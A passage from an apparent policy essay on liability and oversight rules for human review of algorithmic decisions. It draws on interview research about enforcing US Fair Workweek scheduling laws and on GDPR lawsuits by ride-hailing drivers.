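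A duty to follow the system would save lives if the system were right in most of its disagreements with professionals. It would also turn much anticipatory compliance into ordinary obedience, because compliance would no longer be voluntary. But professionals would have little reason to report the system's errors, which are what its developers most need to hear about.

A safe harbour would instead protect people who override a system in good faith and record their reasons. In the model, this lowers the confidence the caseworker needs to override from 92% to 75%. But if lawyers respond by demanding a two-page justification for every override, the extra work can leave her less willing to override than she was with no protection. A safe harbour would also need exceptions, as does the protection for pilots who report their own mistakes.

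Lawmakers could also hold the organisation responsible, much as the judge in the humanities grants case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. An organisation is better placed than a caseworker to test software, reduce workloads and review decisions of both kinds. Holding it responsible helps the caseworker only if it does not pass the pressure on to her. An office may tell staff to override the software more often after losing a lawsuit over a suspended payment, or less often after losing money to fraud. Her instructions will depend partly on who complains. A family that loses its housing support can appeal, but an individual taxpayer is unlikely to sue over a fraudulent payment.

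Existing law covers little of this. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for injuries, property damage and lost data caused by defective software, including AI. A claimant whose only harm is going without money for two months because of a wrong score would need to seek compensation under another law.

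### What happened when regulators tried to enforce similar rules

Few of these laws have been in force long enough for anyone to study how well they work. The closest evidence comes from American "Fair Workweek" laws, which several cities and one state have adopted since 2015. They typically require employers to give hourly workers two weeks' notice of their shifts and to pay extra for late changes, with exceptions such as changes the worker agrees to in writing. For *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2025), Lynn, Kim and colleagues interviewed 38 regulators, employers' lawyers, worker advocates, managers and workers about these laws and the scheduling software meant to help employers obey them.

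Inspectors enforcing these laws have to work out from a software record whether a person made a free and informed choice. Checking human review of AI recommendations is a similar task, though the laws do not concern it. Regulators told Lynn and colleagues that they often could not determine this choice from the record. Seattle, for instance, requires a one-on-one conversation with the worker before an employer can claim one of the exemptions. Inspectors would find a name next to a ticked box, but the workers did not describe any such conversation.

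Software design could also produce the answer that employers preferred. One product showed workers the option to accept extra pay only after they had refused to give it up. Some managers chose whichever reason for a schedule change avoided the payment. Another product asked workers who left early whether this was their own idea or their manager's, and regulators objected that the question was inherently coercive. A worker might well choose "my own request" because she thinks her manager wants her to, and the software would record this anticipatory compliance as a free choice.

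Some rules were also vague. Employers had to give new workers a good-faith estimate of their hours, but one regulator said she never knew what to do with the estimates, because the law did not specify how far the real hours could differ. The term "meaningful human involvement" is vague in the same way. Some agencies also lacked staff who could analyse the data, and had to combine mismatched schedules, time sheets and payroll records.

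These interviews do not show how common such problems are, and Lynn and colleagues did not speak to software companies directly. Some participants also saw advantages, since digital records can expose managers who alter time sheets. But the findings are a good reason to doubt that an inspector could learn much about a caseworker from a box marked "I have exercised my own judgement".

Better records could even make matters worse. The law firm DLA Piper sensibly advises companies to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve their systems. But if managers see reviewers' names in the records, the records could have the same effect as the monthly override report described earlier.

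Giving people more information about the systems that manage them has had limited success too. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, examines lawsuits in which drivers used the GDPR to obtain data about pay and dismissals from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers won important rulings but could not use them to reduce the harm systematically. One difficulty is that such systems may judge workers against one another, so a driver who knows what conduct earned a reward last month would still have to guess what will earn one next month.

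The essay concludes that laws should restrict harmful practices instead of mainly requiring companies to disclose them. For human review, such laws could forbid employers from setting targets for agreement with an algorithm, as managers at naviHealth reportedly did, or from disciplining staff for honest overrides. An inspector can find a target in a manager's emails far more easily than she can establish what a caseworker believed when suspending a claim.
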